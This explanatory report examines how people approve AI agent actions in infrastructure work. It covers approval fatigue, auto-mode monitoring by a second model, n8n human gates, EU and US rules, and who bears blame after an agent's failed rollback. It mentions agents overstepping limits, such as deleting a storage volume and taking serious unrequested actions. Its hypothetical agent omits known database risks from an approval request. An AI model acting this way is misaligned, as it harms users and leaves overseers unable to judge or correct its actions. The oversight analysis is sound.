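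Two groups of actions in this sample resemble infrastructure work. Claude scored each for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated checks of system health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while installing fixes on live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Like Uptime's respondents, the builders of these agents seem to have given them more freedom to monitor than to make changes. But Anthropic published these groups as examples of unusually high risk or autonomy, so they may not be typical.

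### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often reviewers refuse good ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses all ten and 20 good requests, while a careless reviewer refuses one harmful request and 29 good ones. Both approve 97 percent of requests, but the careless reviewer approves nine harmful ones.

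A high approval rate need not come from fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have required a person's approval under the normal settings. A separate AI agent reviewed the 720 and approved 713, or 99 percent. The agent does not get tired, so most of the requests were probably harmless, although it may have missed some dangerous ones.

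An experiment that Anthropic commissioned also found evidence of inattention. Its 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands, and about 5 percent after at least 50 prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer at work, but the decline suggests that approval fatigue is real.

Users are much less likely to accept a plan than a command. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, they reject it 39 percent of the time. Anthropic sees this as a sign of closer scrutiny. Some of the difference must also come from preference, since a user can reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong feature. Paying attention to plans also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts chose the option the agent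 favoured 86 percent of the time, although the researchers had picked that option at random.

An infrastructure team could still benefit from asking engineers to approve plans. An engineer is more likely to think about a plan such as "roll back the payment service, starting with four servers" than about the fortieth command needed to carry it out. But a plan to fix mismatched credentials in PocketOS's staging system would probably not have mentioned deleting a storage volume, so software would also have to check that each command stayed within the approved plan.

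Incident reports show how both kinds of approval can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do, for example because it named only a script to run.

Those 80 cases make up 28 percent of the reports, close to the 25 percent of Claude Code sessions that start without permission prompts. The similarity does not show that skipping the prompts is harmless, because the percentages come from different groups of users and incident reports leave out uneventful sessions.

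Anthropic has compared human approval more directly with "auto mode", in which another model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. However, users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, which would make it look less safe than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

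On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant permission requests lead to unsafe approvals, but wants more independent confirmation that the new mode resists malicious instructions hidden in outside content. The change also makes later usage records harder to interpret, because many users keep the default and will manually approve fewer actions even if they trust agents no more than before. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

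### Approval steps in workflow templates

Another way to find out what people permit is to inspect the workflows they design. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform where people automate work by connecting blocks on a screen. One block might ask a language model to summarise a customer's email, and the next might post the summary to a chat channel.

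The researchers' software followed the connections from each language model for up to six steps, looking for an action in an outside service, such as sending a message. It counted a block as a human gate only if it found strong evidence, such as a special approval block or the phrase "wait for approval". Words like "review" or "manual" were not enough, because they often describe the task instead of a person's role in it. The software classified a template with several paths as human-gated if it found even one human gate.

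| Between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or other processing, but no person | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| No rule or person | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A human gate | 167 | 2.8% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Model's path could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

Many of these templates have no outside action to approve. Of the 4,268 that do, only 3.9 percent have a human gate. Other protection is also limited, because a "rule" in the table may only sort messages by topic, and just 684 of the 6,003 templates had error handling that the researchers could trace to a model's output.

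The count of human gates could be too high or too low. A template with one gated path and three ungated ones counts as human-gated, which exaggerates the protection. On the other hand, the strict search terms may miss unusual gates, and a workflow that only saves email drafts has no approval step even though a person decides whether to send them. Tang and colleagues checked 200 templates by hand and found that their software had traced the paths correctly. However, a random sample of that size would contain only about six human-gated templates, so it is a weak test of how well the software finds them.

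Public templates are also often tutorials or demonstrations. A company might add an approval step before using one, or remove an existing one because it is inconvenient. One template in the study sends the model's draft to a person for approval and, if nobody answers in time, passes the request to a manager instead of publishing the draft. Infrastructure teams could copy this feature.

### How far this applies to infrastructure

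Uptime asked people who run data centres about a hypothetical choice, so they could reject AI without taking on any extra work. On the job, operators who refuse automatic approval have to answer every request themselves. They might therefore become more permissive once they had an agent that was usually right and repeatedly had to wait for their approval. The survey answers also concern cooling and electrical equipment more than the software that restarts servers or rolls back releases.

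Coding records show what people do when approvals interrupt their work, but they probably overstate how much freedom the same people would give an agent in production. A developer can usually restore a file from an earlier version, and a mistake often affects only one project, whereas an engineer who lets an agent reconfigure a payment service risks every customer's purchase. The n8n templates are even less direct evidence, since nearly a third of them mainly generate text and none shows what happened when someone ran the workflow.

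People increasingly use coding agents for infrastructure work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The share devoted mainly to operating software (including deploying, configuring and monitoring it) grew from 14 percent in October 2025 to 21 percent in April 2026. Across all sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. In infrastructure, decisions about how to do a task include some that can cause an outage, such as whether to update a server in place or delete and recreate it.

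Microsoft and Amazon could provide much better evidence, because their agents already work on live infrastructure. Microsoft could show what operators permit by publishing how many customers let Azure SRE Agent act without approval, separately for test and production systems and for each type of action. Amazon could publish how often engineers reject its agent's proposed changes and how often they later reverse approved changes, which would help show whether the engineers' approvals are sound.

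## Legal duties and who answers for an automated action

The law sometimes limits how much freedom operators can give their software. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, though it probably covers few of the programs that manage servers. Two other EU laws, NIS2 and DORA, hold the companies they cover responsible for their infrastructure whether a person or a program changed it.

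### Which infrastructure software counts as high-risk

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The law's oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which include those intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services, data centres and the domain name system.

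The Act explains the term "safety component" in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps readers interpret an EU law (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). Safety components directly protect infrastructure from physical damage, or people and property from harm, but the infrastructure can function without them. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre, because the servers would run without it but a fire could spread unnoticed. Tools used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify.

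In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the legal definition. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* distinguishes two ways a system can still qualify. Its purpose may be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or it may have another purpose but endanger them if it fails. A recital in the new regulation adds that software has no safety function if it serves only to optimise performance, make a service more efficient or automate a task. Such software could still qualify because of the harm its failure would cause.

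The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) are narrower. In critical infrastructure, they count only AI systems that directly protect against physical harm and whose user is an organisation that an EU country has officially identified as critical. The Commission's companion chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. That version may differ because the draft predates the July definition.

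Adding an approval gate does not stop a system from being high-risk, because the European Commission classifies systems by purpose, whether or not a person is involved. A fire-alarm controller remains high-risk even if an engineer confirms each of its decisions. By the same reasoning, an autoscaler does not become high-risk just because nobody watches it. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use here, since directly protecting infrastructure goes beyond such tasks.

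### An autoscaler, a cooling controller and an incident agent

An autoscaler that adds a server whenever memory use passes 80 percent is probably not an AI system under the EU AI Act, because people wrote the whole rule. An autoscaler that learns from data, as Google's Autopilot does, probably is an AI system, but it is very unlikely to be a safety component. Its purpose is efficiency, and if it fails, an online shop loses sales but nobody is physically harmed. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, does not count software that predicts network load as a safety component.

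A cooling controller is harder to classify. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function. But servers can overheat if it fails, and the legal definition includes components whose failure endangers property. The draft guidelines exclude software that optimises infrastructure, and they take into account any backup that could prevent the damage. Google's cooling plants have such a backup in their local control systems. A cooling controller with similar protection would probably fall outside the category, although a court could disagree.

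A separate AI program that shut down equipment in an overheating room would be much more likely to qualify, because the guidelines list triggering a safe stop as a safety function. Software that predicts when a chiller needs maintenance qualifies under the guidelines if neglecting the maintenance could lead directly to physical harm, but they exclude a similar tool for gas pipelines because independent safety systems keep working without it.

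An agent that rolls back payment software can cause an outage but not a fire, so it would probably fall outside the category too. The closest examples concern electricity grids, and they are hard to reconcile. The European Commission includes AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes AI that warns a control centre of a coming outage, partly because that software does not act by itself. An agent with permission to switch off power or cooling equipment would be harder to exclude for that reason. A company could not avoid the rules by splitting the job among several agents, because the guidelines treat linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

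The guidelines count only physical harm, even though Recital 55 gives disruption of social and economic life as one reason for regulating these systems. As a result, this part of the Act would probably not require human oversight of an agent that could cause an outage as large as AWS's in October 2025.

### What Article 14 requires

For systems that do qualify, the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the oversight duty. The provider, which is usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

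- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a person to approve every action. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with some exceptions. A human on the loop can therefore be enough, unless the system acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

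Some of these requirements are hard to meet. Parasuraman and Manzey found, for example, that telling reviewers about automation bias does not prevent it. A stop button is also simpler to design for a cooling controller, which can hand over to conventional rules, than for an agent halfway through a rollback, which would have to finish or reverse the rollback to stop safely.

The company that uses a high-risk system must also assign suitable people to oversee it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* stresses that these people need enough knowledge of AI, training and authority to recognise when something is wrong. An engineer who may approve a shutdown but not refuse one would not have enough authority. Oversight is only one of the Act's safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that other articles cover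 matters such as risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it may keep selling identical units under the same exemption. A fire-alarm controller could remain exempt for many years, while an agent whose supplier regularly replaces its underlying model may lose the exemption much sooner.

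### NIS2 and DORA bind the organisation

NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, covers cloud providers, data centres and other organisations in important sectors. Each EU country puts the directive into national law, so some details vary. A 2024 regulation sets more detailed requirements for cloud providers and similar companies. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied directly to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. The online shop may fall outside both laws, but its cloud provider and bank probably do not.

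The table summarises the rules as the EU originally adopted them.

| | NIS2, for cloud providers | DORA, for financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | Document them, and test and assess them beforehand according to risk | Record, test, assess, approve and verify them |
| Emergency changes | Record the result and why the usual procedure was impossible | Document, reassess and approve them afterwards |
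| First incident report | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Later reports | Fuller notice within 72 hours of becoming aware, final report a month after that notice | Update within 72 hours of the first report, final report within a month of the update |
| Management | Must approve and oversee security measures, and can be liable for breaches | Bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk |

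Neither law exempts changes made by software. For example, the 2024 regulation treats an incident as significant if a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. If an agent deletes a network route and takes a service down for 40 minutes, the provider must report it, just as if an engineer had typed the command. The provider has only a day to make the first report and about a month to explain the cause, which gives it a practical reason to keep good records of its agents' actions.

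DORA comes closer than the AI Act to requiring an approval gate. The more detailed rules under DORA require financial firms to keep the function that approves changes independent of those that request and implement them. An agent therefore shouldn't approve its own rollback. The rules do not make clear whether a separate program may approve the rollback, or whether managers may approve a class of changes in advance. A bank could reasonably argue that an autoscaler that varies the number of servers between thirty and sixty is operating within an approved setting, and that only altering those limits counts as a change. That argument would be much weaker for an agent that can choose any command.

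Under both laws, a company making an emergency change can repair the failing service first and complete part of the usual procedure later, as long as it documents what happened. This allows an urgent rollback without a long review, but if a company called every rollback an emergency, none would go through the normal procedure.

A financial firm also remains fully responsible for complying with DORA when it buys technology from a supplier. If a cloud company's agent takes down a bank's payment system, the bank still has to answer to its regulator, even if the supplier has broken its contract.

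### CISA's advice on AI

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment, such as a data centre's cooling and power controls. The partners include the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

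The risks that CISA and its partners name include AI bypassing safety processes and model drift, in which a model gradually stops matching the equipment it describes. For example, a controller trained before a company replaced its pumps might predict temperatures badly afterwards. Their guidance closes by emphasising human-in-the-loop decisions, failsafes and anomaly detection, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. With a cooling controller that acts every five minutes, people would have to decide on its limits instead of each setting.

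On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released further advice, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The advice, written for developers, vendors and operators, describes the cybersecurity risks of AI agents and safeguards against them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA offers guide for careful agentic AI adoption*.

Neither document is a law, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring the advice. But a customer can make the advice binding by writing it into a contract. After a failure, a court may also treat official advice as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

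### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame whoever last touched the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how this can place responsibility on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

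One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators made mistakes, but they were relying on a misleading instrument.

An approval gate can create the same problem. A company can easily add an "approve" button, and every harmful action then has an employee's name beside it. If the reviewer has too little time or information to notice a mistake, the button shifts the blame to them but does little to prevent the harm.

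### Who answers for an approval given in eight seconds?

Suppose the online shop's agent wakes an engineer at 3:10 a.m. for approval to roll back the payment software. The request includes a plausible diagnosis and reports that the dry run succeeded. The engineer approves it after eight seconds. The old release writes to the order database in an outdated format and corrupts several hundred orders. The agent had retrieved release notes that mentioned the format change but did not include this information in its request.

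The case for blaming the engineer is that the shop gave the engineer authority to refuse, and refusing would have prevented the damage. The engineer also took only eight seconds, about half the median time of the fastest group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. But the engineer could not have learned about the database from the screen, and investigating would have prolonged the outage. The engineer would deserve more blame if the request had clearly stated that orders could be lost, or if the shop had told engineers to check the release notes first.

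A colleague who gave the agent its permissions weeks earlier had more time to think. If the agent had caused the damage with access it did not need, as at PocketOS, that colleague could have prevented it by withholding that access. But in this case the agent needed permission to roll back releases to do its job. The missing protection was a check that the old release could work with the current database, and the person who set up the agent's account may not have been responsible for that check.

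The shop controlled most of the conditions. It chose the agent, decided what the approval screen would show, and had one tired engineer cover the night. It also benefits when fast approvals keep the service running. Roda argues that responsible use of AI in software development depends partly on whether people's capacity to review its output keeps pace. Only the shop can provide that capacity. Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer failure to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. A company can also check for those, so the case shows how hard it is to separate the two levels.

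The agent's supplier could have prevented the mistake for all its customers. If the agent had information about the database and left it out of the request, the supplier has a defect to fix. The supplier would be less responsible if the shop had never given the agent access to the release notes, or had switched off a compatibility check that the supplier recommended. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that accountability for new risks at work belongs with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology. Both are trade-union officials with reason to favour protecting workers, but their position fits this case well.

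The shop should answer to its customers, since they dealt with the shop and had no say in how it ran its servers. In most legal systems, an employer is generally liable to outsiders for mistakes employees make in the course of their work. The shop can then seek compensation from the supplier if the contract allows it. Disciplining the engineer would make sense only if the engineer had ignored on-screen information or a procedure there was time to follow.

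Companies can divide these responsibilities before anything goes wrong. The EU's voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models offers one scheme. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers who follow the code must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not cover the shop's use of an agent, but the shop could do something similar by naming a manager who owns the risk of bad rollbacks and can pay for a second engineer at night.

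### What logs and separate identities can settle

A good log can show, for example, that an agent proposed a rollback at 3:10, that an engineer approved it eight seconds later, and which commands followed. The agent needs its own identity for this, because if it shares an account with the engineer, investigators might conclude that the engineer typed a command the agent issued.

Without such records, the people involved may be unable to defend themselves. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker. The driver cannot establish what went wrong because no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. For the shop's engineer, the most useful record would be a copy of the approval screen as it appeared, because the damage depended on what the screen left out.

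A log cannot show whether the engineer understood the request or whether eight seconds was reasonable during an outage. It can identify the agent, but an agent can't pay compensation or be dismissed, so people still have to decide who is responsible for its actions.

Logs can even make blame less fair, because they record exactly who approved an action and when, while the decision to have one engineer cover the night may appear only in an old budget. The shop can partly correct this by also recording who set the agent's permissions, who designed the approval screen, and who accepted the risk of letting one tired person decide.

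### What cloud contracts usually compensate

Even when a supplier is clearly at fault, its customers may recover little. Standard cloud contracts usually promise a certain level of availability and, if the supplier misses it, offer service credits toward a later bill. They commonly exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's total liability, often at about what the customer paid over the previous year.

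Suppose the shop pays its cloud provider $20,000 a month and loses $500 for every minute its payment service is down. Its contract gives a 30 percent credit if availability falls below 99 percent in a month. A 14-hour outage reduces availability in a 30-day month to about 98.1 percent, so the shop loses $420,000 and receives a $6,000 credit. Even if the shop could sue, a cap of one year's fees would limit its compensation to $240,000.

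The shop would probably get no credit for the corrupted orders, because the cloud provider's servers kept running and these contracts usually exclude failures caused by the customer's own software or instructions. If the provider also supplied the agent, its availability promise would normally guarantee that the agent responded, but not that its advice was right.

DORA gives financial firms a somewhat stronger position. Their contracts must describe service levels and require the supplier to help with incidents, free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. DORA does not make the supplier cover all of a firm's losses.

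New EU product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A supplier can therefore owe compensation for a defective program without proof of negligence. But the rules compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of data they do not use professionally, so the shop could not use them to recover its lost sales. To be compensated for an agent's bad repair, the shop has to negotiate for compensation before signing the contract or buy insurance against the loss.
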